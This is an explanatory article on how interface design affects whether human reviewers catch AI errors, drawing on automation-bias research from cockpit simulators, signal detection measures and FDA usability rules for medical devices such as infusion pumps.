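# Designing interfaces that let people catch AI errors

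## What catching an AI error requires and how it is measured

Human oversight of an AI system means checking its output and intervening when the output is wrong. For example, a radiologist reads a scan on which software has circled a suspicious spot, a programmer approves or refuses a command proposed by a coding agent, or a lecturer checks exam marks given by a language model. Each is a reviewer, someone who must accept, correct or reject the output. Reviewers miss many errors, for reasons that psychologists and engineers began to study in cockpits and control rooms long before language models existed. Whether they catch an error depends a good deal on the interface, including what it shows and in what order, how much work a rejection takes, and whether anyone tests the setup by inserting errors on purpose.

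### Oversight and the reject button

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that oversight is effective if it reliably reduces the risks that using the system would otherwise bring, and that reliable error detection is crucial to this. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) apply this standard to the overseer by asking whether that person can detect inaccurate or inadequate output and intervene appropriately before it does damage.

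Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer needs four things: an action that would avert the harm, enough knowledge to foresee the harm and choose that action, the self-control to carry it out, and the intention to do the job properly. A reject button provides at most the first. Sometimes it provides only what they call a pseudo-option, as when the button does not work or the workplace ignores the overseer's decisions by default.

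Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways an auditor could certify oversight. The first is a checklist, with items such as whether a stop button exists and whether training was completed. An organisation could tick every box while its overseers catch nothing. The second is to have overseers use the system for a set time and see whether they detect and override bad outputs. This costs far more, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another.

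### The steps of a catch

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervening. For monitoring, a cue has to be available, and the overseer has to notice and interpret it. For intervening, the overseer has to be able to act, and the action has to be feasible. A reviewer catches an error in five steps: noticing that the output needs a check, finding evidence that could expose the error, reading the evidence correctly, deciding, and acting. A reviewer who fails at any step misses the error, so one who succeeds at each step 90% of the time, independently of the others, catches only 59% of errors.

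Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check the points that OpenAI's o4-mini model had given to 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. They had a printed sample solution to compare against. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

With so little time, a marker has to notice which answers need close checking. An interface can help by ranking the outputs or flagging the doubtful ones, but reviewers who get flags may come to treat everything unflagged as safe.

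To catch an error, a person also needs evidence other than the AI's own verdict. If the interface shows a student's text next to the sample solution, a marker can find the missing line of the proof instead of just agreeing or disagreeing with "4 out of 6 points". Gaube and colleagues warn about cues that arrive late or are scattered across several systems, as happens in many workplaces.

Even when the evidence is in plain view, reviewers need enough subject knowledge to recognize an error. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve people with teaching experience scored teaching videos. The narration of one video on meiosis wrongly placed DNA copying in Prophase I instead of the earlier S phase. All twelve accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI judge under study flagged the mistake. A textbook diagram beside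 the video might have helped the reviewers catch it, but a tidier layout would not have.

Even the seemingly simpler steps of deciding and acting depend on the interface, which can make one answer harder to give than the other. Accepting usually takes a click. If rejecting takes a form, a written reason and a conversation with a colleague, a reviewer who is only fairly sure there is an error will tend to accept. Gaube and colleagues count effort, delay and cost among the things that make an intervention less feasible, and they mention productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance. People also have to act in time, since correcting a mark is much less useful after the university has sent out the results.

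### Automation bias and the errors it produces

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, quoted by Sterz and colleagues, described how people use the aid as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka defines two kinds of mistake people make when using automated aids. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not point it out. For example, grading software flags five doubtful answers, and the marker checks those five but overlooks a sixth that was badly graded. A commission error is following the aid's wrong advice despite available evidence against it, as when a marker approves the software's award of full points for an answer that the sample solution in hand shows to be wrong.

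An omission error means that the reviewer failed to notice the problem. A commission error is harder to diagnose because the reviewer may not have looked at the contrary evidence, or may have looked and trusted the machine more. The difference matters to designers because making the evidence more prominent helps a reviewer who did not look, but may do little for one who looked and discounted it.

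Aids can be useful despite both errors. In a flight simulation, Skitka found that people with an aid did better overall than people without one, but missed far more of the events that the aid failed to flag. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such experiments, links both errors to imperfect aids, and in practice all aids are imperfect.

Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong. The term is broader than automation bias because it describes only the outcome. A reviewer may make a real effort to find errors and still accept a wrong output because they lack the knowledge to see the fault. This is overreliance without automation bias.

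### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory took its modern form in the 1950s, in research on how people pick out faint signals from noise. When a person reviews AI outputs, the signal is a wrong output. The reviewer scores a hit by rejecting or correcting a wrong output and a false alarm by rejecting a correct one. The hit rate is therefore the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects or corrects. The false alarm rate is the false rejection rate, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects.

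The theory assumes that every output leaves the reviewer with some impression of wrongness, weak or strong. Wrong outputs leave stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap, because some correct outputs look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer sets a threshold, the decision criterion, and rejects whatever lies above it. With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate, the two standard measures are:

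d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impression left by wrong outputs and the average left by correct ones. When d′ is zero, the reviewer cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages, and a positive value means the reviewer is reluctant to reject. Used this way, both formulas assume that the two groups form normal curves of equal width, a simplification that may not hold in practice.

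Separating d′ from the threshold matters because an interface can raise the catch rate by changing either one. Better evidence makes wrong outputs easier to tell from good ones, which raises d′. A stern warning may only lower the threshold, so that the reviewer rejects more outputs of every kind, including good ones. The catch rate alone doesn't show which has happened. Langer and colleagues propose applying signal detection theory to oversight because it separates what affects people's ability to detect errors from what affects their readiness to report them.

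Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found that AI recommendations shifted people's decision threshold without significantly changing their accuracy. Their 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, so the signal was a theme, not an AI error. Some saw an AI recommendation that was right 70% of the time. Their criterion was 0.19 lower than that of people with no AI, or 0.34 lower if the recommendation came with an explanation, meaning they needed less evidence to declare a theme present. Sensitivity (d′) did not differ significantly between the groups either. Each person judged only ten items in each phase, so the study could have missed a modest difference in sensitivity, but the result still shows that equal accuracy can conceal a different mix of errors.

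### A thousand outputs

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs and 50 of them are wrong. A rubber-stamper accepts them all, so 95% of the accepted outputs are correct, but the catch rate is zero. A checker catches 20 of the 50 wrong outputs and wrongly rejects 19 of the 950 correct ones, for a catch rate of 40% and a false rejection rate of 2%. Since z(0.40) is about −0.25 and z(0.02) is about −2.05, the checker's d′ is about 1.8 and c is about 1.15. The checker therefore distinguishes wrong outputs from correct ones fairly well but is markedly reluctant to reject any. Of the checker's 39 rejections, 20 are right. The table also shows the same two reviewers with a better AI system, which gets 5 outputs in 1,000 wrong.

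| Wrong outputs in 1,000 | Reviewer | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs rejected | Decisions that were right | Rejections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Rubber-stamper | 0 | 0 | 95.0% | no rejections |
| 50 | Checker | 20 | 19 | 95.1% | 51% |
| 5 | Rubber-stamper | 0 | 0 | 99.5% | no rejections |
| 5 | Checker | 2 | about 20 | 97.7% | 9% |

The two reviewers have the same overall accuracy when 50 outputs are wrong, and the rubber-stamper has higher accuracy when 5 are wrong. Accuracy here mostly measures the AI system's performance.

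Approval counts are no better. The checker approves 96.1% of outputs, but someone who rejected 39 outputs at random would have the same approval rate and catch about two errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, but that rate doesn't show how many of the approvals were mistakes. A test that planted one dangerous command in each session could show this, and the 1,053 paid testers caught the command 13.6% of the time.

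Time on screen is a similarly weak measure. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who got only a recommendation, but the slower group was not significantly more accurate.

The catch rate and the false rejection rate together measure oversight, and computing either requires knowing which outputs were wrong. Researchers usually ensure this by planting errors. Dong and colleagues had their twelve experts score the videos alone, then showed them the AI's scores, some of which the researchers had shifted by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts knew that the assistant could be wrong but not that anyone had altered its scores. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the sound scores, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the two-point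 errors and 55% of the four-point ones.

The same experts could also revise their own scores, and did so in 21% of cases where the AI score was a planted error and 17% of cases where it was sound. Dong and colleagues interpret this as a gap between detecting errors and acting on them. That may be a little harsh, since an expert who had scored the video correctly alone was right to leave that score unchanged. Still, a log of changed scores could hardly have been used to tell which experts had noticed which errors.

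### When errors are rare

The researchers in that study altered 34 of the 120 scores shown, more than a quarter. Most systems that people pay for err less often, so a larger share of a reviewer's rejections are wrong. The checker in the table has the same two rates at every error frequency, but when 5 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, only about one rejection in eleven is right. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* describes the same problem in cars, where few alarms signal a real collision, even with a sensitive detector, because collisions are so rare. The checker makes ten wasted interruptions for each useful one, and some of them probably irritate a colleague, so the checker might understandably start to reject less.

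The theory gives a figure for how much less. If p is the prevalence of errors, the threshold that makes the most decisions right is

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

For a reviewer with a d′ of 1.8, the criterion that maximises accuracy is 1.64 when 5% of outputs are wrong, and the reviewer catches 23% of errors. When 0.5% are wrong, the criterion rises to 2.94 and the catch rate falls to about 2%. At that error rate, a reviewer who wants only to be right as often as possible should let about 98 of every 100 errors pass, even with no loss of skill. People do shift in this direction, missing more targets and raising fewer false alarms as targets get rarer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a field experiment on data labelling, found this pattern again.

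The formula gives equal weight to a missed error and a needless rejection, though they are seldom equally bad. If a miss is k times as bad, the fraction inside the logarithm is divided by k. But with 5 wrong outputs in 1,000, a miss has to be 199 times as bad as a needless rejection before the best threshold comes down to the midpoint. At that threshold, the checker would catch four of the five errors but reject 183 of the 995 correct outputs, which few workplaces would be likely to tolerate for long. Higher sensitivity avoids so many needless rejections. A reviewer with a d′ of 3 who wrongly rejects 2% of correct outputs catches 83% of errors, although only about one in six of the reviewer's rejections is right.

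## Cockpit simulator experiments on automation bias

By the late 1980s, airliner computers had taken over much of the monitoring that pilots once did. NASA's incident reporting system already had a code for "complacency", roughly a crew's unjustified assumption that all was well. Researchers could not tell from incident reports whether complacency made people miss failures. In a simulator, they can make the automation fail at chosen moments and count how many failures people catch.

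### Watching automation that never changes

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two such experiments on a desktop flight simulation, with 40 people in all. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described one of them, with 24 adults. Each person manually kept a target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks, while software monitored four meters and corrected pointers that drifted off centre. Sixteen of these malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. When the software missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to spot the drifting pointer and press the right key.

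For half the participants, the software was equally reliable in every block, catching 14 of the 16 malfunctions for some and 9 of the 16 for others. For the other half, its reliability switched between those two levels every ten minutes. After the fourth block, the switching group was catching more than 80% of the malfunctions the software missed, while the constant group caught only about a third, even though both groups had the same number to catch on average. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters turned the software off. The constant group improved but still did worse than the switching group.

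Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form an early opinion of a machine and stop revising it if the machine's behavior gives them no reason to. Oddly, whether the software missed two malfunctions per block or seven made no significant difference to the constant group. But with about six people at each level, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference.

In the other experiment, monitoring the meters was the only task. People were very efficient at detecting the drifting pointers that the software missed, whether or not its reliability varied. They could see the pointers well enough, but missed them when they had other tasks to do.

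### People with and without an aid

Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked whether people would have missed the same events without automation. Eighty students flew eight simulated trials of a little over eight minutes each. They had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone or the aircraft passing a waypoint on a map. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong recommendation for six more. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

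According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), students with an automated aid missed 41% of the events it didn't flag, compared with 3% for students without the aid. They also followed 65% of its wrong prompts. Only one student followed none of the six wrong prompts, while 23% followed all of them.

The average scores in Skitka's report show how much the aid helped. The unaided score in the "aid wrong" row is the total minus the other two rows.

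| Type of event | Number of events | Correct with aid | Correct without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, students got about eleven events right that they would otherwise have got wrong, and about six wrong that they would otherwise have got right. The 3% miss rate probably slightly understates how often the unaided students missed events, since Skitka counted any key press, even a wrong one, as a catch on the events the aid did not flag. This lenient scoring can't explain a gap as wide as 41% to 3%, because it applied to both groups.

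### Airline pilots and a false fire alarm

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested professional pilots of computerised aircraft because students taking part for course credit have little at stake and only minutes of training. The pilots flew simulated flights with automation failures built in. According to Aviation Today, they flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. During one flight, the alerting system gave a false engine fire warning. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, even though the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of a fire.

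The same pilots wrote on a questionnaire afterwards that an alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" confirming cues that had never appeared, so asking reviewers afterwards is a poor way to find out what they checked.

Aviation Today mentions another simulator study that did compare levels of automation. In it, 25% of the pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of the crews with auto-sensing equipment.

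### Whether relying on the aid was reasonable

A student who always followed Skitka's aid would have got 88 events right. The aided students scored almost exactly that, and the unaided students scored less, so following the aid looks sensible on those numbers. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a similar case in medicine, an experiment with 40 clinicians reading knee scans. AI raised accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining mistakes.

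In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that someone who seldom checks a reliable system is complacent only if an ideal observer would check it more often, and that the complacency researchers had not worked out how often that was. This is a strong objection to the 1993 result. Parasuraman and colleagues had told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel while also supervising the software, so it is hard to fault participants for doing roughly that.

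The objection that students were sensibly saving their attention is weaker for commission errors. Skitka's students could have glanced at the gauge after each announcement from the aid, which would have kept most of the eleven-event gain and avoided most of the wrong responses. The gauges sat directly below the aid's messages on the same 14-inch screen. If the students were saving attention for other work, that work should have improved, but their joystick tracking was not significantly better than the unaided students', and they found the work just as hard.

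The pilots' behaviour is even harder to defend as a rational policy, because they themselves had said that shutting down the engine on the alert alone was the less safe choice. That judgement weakens the argument that a real fire calls for speed.

The objection holds up better for omission errors. A person can catch these only by constantly scanning the gauges for an event that the aid nearly always signals. Whether that is worth the effort depends on the consequences of a miss, and in a student experiment there are none.

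Checking also takes more work in a real cockpit than on Skitka's screen. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, points out that modern displays hide information in layers, and that the meaning of a number can depend on the system's mode. Her example is an Airbus A320 that crashed into a mountain near Strasbourg. The pilots apparently meant to descend at 3.3 degrees, but they had the system in a different mode, in which the setting "-33" commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The setting was displayed throughout, but the pilots also had to notice the mode to see that it was wrong.

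### Effort, trust and attention

Skitka attributes automation bias mostly to people saving effort. She told Aviation Today that people like to take shortcuts, and that an aid that is usually right makes the shortcut more appealing. People may also slack off as they do in groups, treating the computer as a colleague who shares the job. In her data, students who felt that the aid let them hand off responsibility made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors.

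Skitka then tested whether people who follow wrong advice overlook the contrary evidence or discount it. Seventy students read about an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while its gauges showed the other engine failing. She told them how reliable each source was and asked which engine they would shut down. They generally went with the more reliable source, and when the two were equally reliable, they showed no significant preference for the computer. Two more groups, given scenarios about a faulty car and an overheating nuclear reactor, showed no overall preference for the computer either. Skitka concludes that people who obey a wrong prompt in the simulator have mostly failed to look at the contrary evidence. If so, making that evidence more prominent should help them catch the error.

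Written scenarios, however, are an easier test than a cockpit because they remove the time pressure and competing tasks, and they give a reliability percentage that no cockpit displays. In the car and reactor scenarios, people also tended to favour whichever source called for action. In the simulator, the aid always recommended an action while the gauges usually indicated that none was needed, so some of the apparent deference to the computer may have been a preference for acting.

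Skitka's students relied on the aid even though they underrated it, estimating that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Overrating the aid therefore does not explain her results. There is better evidence that people defer to the aid's judgment. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick concluded that commission errors came partly from failing to take in other information and partly from believing that the aid's judgment was superior. This is less hopeful for designers than the conclusion from the paper scenarios.

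*Bias in the Loop*, a recent experiment on how people evaluate AI suggestions, supports both accounts. Attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than anything else measured, and people sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably. Effort also mattered, as participants who had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged an error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions.

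In their 2010 review of this research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treat attention as the central factor. They argue that people with several tasks shift attention away from whatever the automation is handling, and that every stretch without visible trouble encourages them to shift more. This explains why people did so well when the meters were their only task, which would be surprising if the cause were laziness or trust. It also explains why switching reliability helped, since the unreliable periods kept drawing attention back to the meters. The review also covers a case in which people called up all the relevant readings but did not take them in, and so still accepted a wrong diagnosis. The attention account explains Skitka's tracking result less well, because the attention that her students withdrew from the gauges did not visibly go to another task.

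In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Christopher Wickens and colleagues had participants run a process control simulation with an aid that worked perfectly for several trials, then either disappeared or gave a wrong answer. Accuracy fell much more when the aid was wrong than when it disappeared. A wrong answer looks the same as a right one, whereas people can see that an aid is missing and presumably go back to the evidence.

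### What made people catch more

Varying the software's reliability had a large effect in 1993, but deliberately making a cockpit system less reliable to keep the crew alert is not a realistic option. Temporarily handing the task back to the crew is more practical. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people monitor an automated engine display over three half-hour sessions while they did two other tasks by hand. All groups caught few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. Some participants then took over the engine task for ten minutes before the software resumed it. After that, they caught significantly more failures than people whose software had run throughout. Handing the task back only to those who had been monitoring badly worked about as well, and would spare everyone else the interruption.

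The interruption itself may do little harm. In the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant drop in performance when people returned to manual control after ten minutes of automation. This is weak evidence because each group had only six people.

The results on accountability are inconsistent. In the 2000 study, students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Being accountable for something else, such as tracking, did not reduce these errors. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar result for 52 students who had to tell friend from enemy in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but making them accountable removed the difference.

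Imposed accountability had no significant effect on the airline pilots. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked more and made fewer errors, but Mosier and colleagues found this correlation after the fact, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Kupfer and colleagues (2023) studied automation bias in AI-assisted hiring. According to BrainFacts, stressing that users were responsible for the final decision did not help, but showing them ratings on several factors instead of one overall score did. One way to reconcile these findings is that accountability works when it gives people a new reason to check, as it does for students who expect to justify each decision. Airline pilots already had that reason, and reminding recruiters of their responsibility doesn't mean that anyone will ask them to explain their decisions.

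Adding a second person did not help. Skitka had 48 students fly alone and 96 fly in pairs. Both members of a pair watched for events, and the co-pilot also did multiplication problems to stand in for navigation and radio work. On average, participants missed 31% of the events the aid did not flag and followed 54% of its wrong prompts, and pairs did not differ significantly from individuals. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss only about 10%. Either the partners missed the same events, or each left some of the watching to the other. The multiplication problems may have made the test slightly unfair to pairs, though real co-pilots are busy too.

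The same experiment tested cheaper remedies. Adding the word "Verify" to every prompt had no effect, and neither did training that told people they must verify every recommendation. Students whose training explained the two kinds of error, and how people come to make them, followed 43% of the wrong prompts, compared with 64% after ordinary training. They still missed just as many of the events that the aid failed to announce.

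### Monitoring without practice

All these remedies depend on the person still knowing how to do the job. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge questioned that assumption in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay on process control and flight. She argued that designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. But people keep a skill by using it and learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and automation takes away both opportunities. The failures left to the operator also tend to be unusual and to require more skill than routine work. Bainbridge thought that the early automated plants relied on skills their operators had gained by doing the job by hand, which their successors would not do. She concluded that operators of more reliable systems need more training because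 they get so little practice at work.

The simulator experiments last only a couple of hours, so they can't test whether relying on automation erodes pilots' skills over time. Stephen Casner, a NASA research psychologist, studied working airline pilots instead. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) reports his finding that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the thinking skills they need in unexpected situations. Their hand-flying held up fairly well even when they seldom practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display and recognising instrument failures. This is a problem for oversight, because a person monitoring automation depends on those skills.

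Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published the most direct medical test in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* in 2025. They studied four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible polyps during colonoscopies, and compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it. The drop (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points) remained after adjustment for factors such as the patient's age and sex.

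The comparison was not randomised, so the patients examined without AI in the later period may have differed in ways that the adjustment did not capture. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, replied that the total number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled after the AI was introduced, and that tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas with or without it. He also doubted that experienced doctors would lose a skill within three months. That doubt seems fair, since each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But habits could change faster. An endoscopist used to seeing a box around each polyp may search the screen less actively when working without AI.

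## Usability engineering for medical devices, with infusion pumps as the example

The cockpit experiments help explain why people miss automation failures. Makers of medical devices have a written procedure for finding and fixing such problems before a product goes on sale, called usability engineering or, in the United States, human factors engineering. Under this procedure, they treat a dangerous mistake by an ordinary user as the result of a design fault that they should remove.

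Infusion pumps are a good example of the procedure. A pump pushes fluid from a bag or syringe into a patient at a rate that a nurse programs, and a wrong rate can kill the patient. Many of the pump's safety features require the nurse to compare a value on a screen with other evidence and then confirm or correct it, which is the same kind of work that people do when they review an AI system.

### Use errors as design faults

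The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices sold in the United States. Its *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) defines a use error as an action or omission that the manufacturer did not expect, that led to a result the user did not expect, and that did or could cause harm. Results caused only by device failure don't count as use errors.

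The definition doesn't mention carelessness, and in its hypothetical examples the FDA mostly looks for causes in the device. In one, users type a patient's weight in pounds into a device that accepts only kilograms, and the remedy is to make the unit more noticeable. In another, a user ignores a warning that the device is overheating because earlier warnings on the same device were false, and the first remedy the FDA lists is to reduce the false alarms.

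The FDA does exclude abnormal use. Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, summarises the current definition as a conscious, deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and that no further reasonable change to the interface could control. Putting a reviewer who approves AI output without reading it in this category would usually excuse the designer too readily. The FDA treats bad habits that a manufacturer could have anticipated as hazards to control, and after decades of research on automation bias, unread approvals are easy to anticipate.

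### From a list of tasks to a finished design

The FDA revised its human factors guidance on August 3, 2026, for the first time in ten years. According to Research Collective, the revision updates the definitions, shortens the section on documentation and drops an appendix with a model report. The FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026), a companion guidance from May, now covers what to send to the agency. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) concludes that the FDA's core expectations have not changed. The revised guidance still consists of recommendations, so a manufacturer can use another approach that meets the legal requirements.

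IEC 62366-1, the international standard on usability engineering for medical devices, sets out much the same steps, and the August revision brought the FDA's definitions closer to the standard's. The standard's term for the final test is "summative evaluation", and the FDA's is "human factors validation testing".

The manufacturer begins by describing the users, the places where they will use the device, and the interface. For a pump, the users may be nurses on a ward or patients at home, who may have poor eyesight or unsteady hands. The ward may be dark, noisy and full of other pumps. The interface covers everything the user sees, hears or touches, including labels, alarms and training as well as the screen.

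The next step is to break the use of the device into tasks. The FDA lists seven for a blood glucose meter, starting with inserting the test strip and ending with reading the value, interpreting it and deciding what to do. A person reviewing an AI system's output has to do those last three tasks too, and a designer whose task list ends at "the system displays a warning" has left them out.

Some tasks are critical, meaning that a user who does them wrongly or not at all could cause serious harm. Risk normally combines the severity of a harm with its probability, but the FDA puts more weight on severity here because the probability of a use error is hard to estimate. Designers often don't know an error is possible until they watch someone make it. A team can work forwards from each task to what might go wrong, or backwards from a harm to its possible causes, but either method finds only the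 errors the team can imagine.

Formative tests are meant to find the remaining problems. The manufacturer watches people try a mock-up or prototype, changes the design and tests again. These tests can be small and informal. Participants may think aloud, and the company's own employees may take part, although they may know the device too well to make the mistakes a customer would. If a manufacturer skips this stage and then discovers a design flaw in the final test, it has in effect run a formative test at a much higher cost.

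The FDA takes its order of preference for fixing problems from ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. Safe design comes first, such as a connector that fits only the right port. Protective measures in the device, such as an interlock, an alert or a warning screen, come second. Written warnings and training come last, because the manual may not be at hand and people forget what they learned. Most hazards need more than one of these measures.

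In one of the FDA's examples, a dialysis machine user connects fresh and used dialysis fluid to the wrong ports because the containers look alike and all the connectors are identical. Giving each container a different connector makes the mistake impossible, and in its table the FDA asks for no validation test of that fix. More distinctive labels only make the mistake less likely, so the manufacturer has to test whether they work.

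Asking a person to approve an AI system's output is a risk control, but a rather weak one by this standard, because it depends on someone paying attention every time. A designer who followed the order of preference would first ask whether the system could be safe without the approval, for instance if it were allowed to take only actions that staff can undo. The FDA's list of safe designs also includes automating tasks that people do badly by hand. For AI oversight, that could mean removing the reviewer, which brings back Lisanne Bainbridge's problem that people are left to handle the unusual and difficult failures.

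### Rules for the final test

The validation test uses the finished interface. Participants must represent the real users and perform every critical task under conditions realistic enough for the results to apply to real use. The FDA sets a general minimum of 15 people from each distinct group of users, so a pump for both nurses and patients needs at least 30. The manufacturer's employees can't take part unless all the device's users work for the manufacturer, as they may with specialised repair equipment.

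Several rules prevent the test from making people more careful than they would be at work. Participants aren't allowed to think aloud, because people don't normally use a device that way. They have the manual if real users would have it, but nobody tells them to open it. Their training has to match what real users will get, and there has to be a gap between the training and the test so that some of what they learned can fade. For some devices a lunch break is long enough, while for others the FDA suggests a day or more.

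Observers record what the participants do, including close calls in which someone makes an error and recovers. They ask about these only after all the tasks are over, using open, neutral questions. Interviews can't replace observation, because a participant may make several errors, notice none of them and have no complaints. In *A Summative Usability Evaluation of an Infusion Pump Through Simulation-Based Testing*, nurses reported a low mental workload and thought programming errors were unlikely, but the researchers recorded difficulties, near-misses and failures. The nurses finished every operating task within three minutes, but the FDA doesn't treat speed as a sign of success unless the task is urgent, such as using a defibrillator.

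If people make serious use errors in the test, the manufacturer has to find the cause. In one hypothetical case, three participants start flushing a pump's tubing before disconnecting it from the patient. Observers can't tell why, but in interviews all three say the options on the screen confused them, as do two participants who made no error. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and tests it again, and this time no one makes the error.

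The FDA does not accept a promise of "additional training" or rewritten instructions as a remedy unless the manufacturer has data showing that the change works. It also does not accept a plan to fix the fault in the next version. Under such a rule, an organisation whose reviewers had missed AI errors could not respond by reminding them to check carefully unless it could show that the reminder raised the catch rate. The word "Verify", which Skitka added to every prompt in her flight simulator, would not have met that standard.

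### Redesigning a painkiller pump

A patient-controlled analgesia pump lets patients give themselves a dose of painkiller by pressing a button. A nurse first enters the dose and the concentration of the drug in the vial. The engineer Kim Vicente and his colleagues chose to redesign the Abbott Lifecare 4100, which according to ISMP Canada, a medication safety organisation, accounted for about 75% of the use of such pumps in the United States. Several patients had reportedly died while connected to it after someone entered the wrong concentration.

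Entering the wrong drug concentration is dangerous because the pump measures out volume. Suppose a doctor orders doses of 1 mg and the vial contains 5 mg per millilitre, but the nurse enters 1 mg per millilitre. The pump delivers a full millilitre each time, so the patient gets 5 mg while the display shows 1 mg. A nurse who checks the displayed dose against the order will find nothing wrong, because the correct concentration is on the vial.

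Lin, Isla and Doniz compared the redesigned interface with the original in *Applying Human Factors to the Design of Medical Equipment* (1998). People using the new interface programmed the pump faster, made fewer errors and reported lower mental workload. Both versions did the same job, so the improvement came from the interface. The comparison can't show how many deaths the redesign would have prevented, because fatal errors are too rare to measure in a laboratory.

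Abbott, the manufacturer, disputed the diagnosis. At its request, another specialist wrote a letter to APSF (2000), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, calling Vicente's explanation and proposed solution flawed. The writer thought that reducing programming errors required a human factors approach to the whole system. This view has some merit, because a pump's screen is only one part of how a hospital prescribes, labels and gives drugs. The writer did agree with Vicente that pressing a button doesn't show what the person looked at or thought about, which matters a good deal for AI oversight. A record that a nurse accepted a concentration on a confirmation screen is not evidence that the nurse read the vial.

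### Limits that nurses can override

Most hospital pumps are now "smart" pumps, which check doses against a library that sets a permitted range for each drug. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* reports that 89.5% of US hospitals used the technology in 2018. If a nurse enters a dose beyond a soft limit, the pump displays a warning that the nurse can override. If the dose is beyond a hard limit, the nurse must change it or exit the safety software. Both limits are protective measures in the FDA's order of preference, but a soft limit leaves the decision to a nurse who may be in a hurry.

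Trbovich, Pinkney and Cafazzo (2010), in *The impact of traditional and smart pump infusion technology*, tested nurses with different pumps on a simulated hospital ward. Nurses with smart pumps corrected wrong doses more often than nurses with traditional pumps when the dose exceeded a hard limit, but there was no significant difference when it exceeded only a soft limit.

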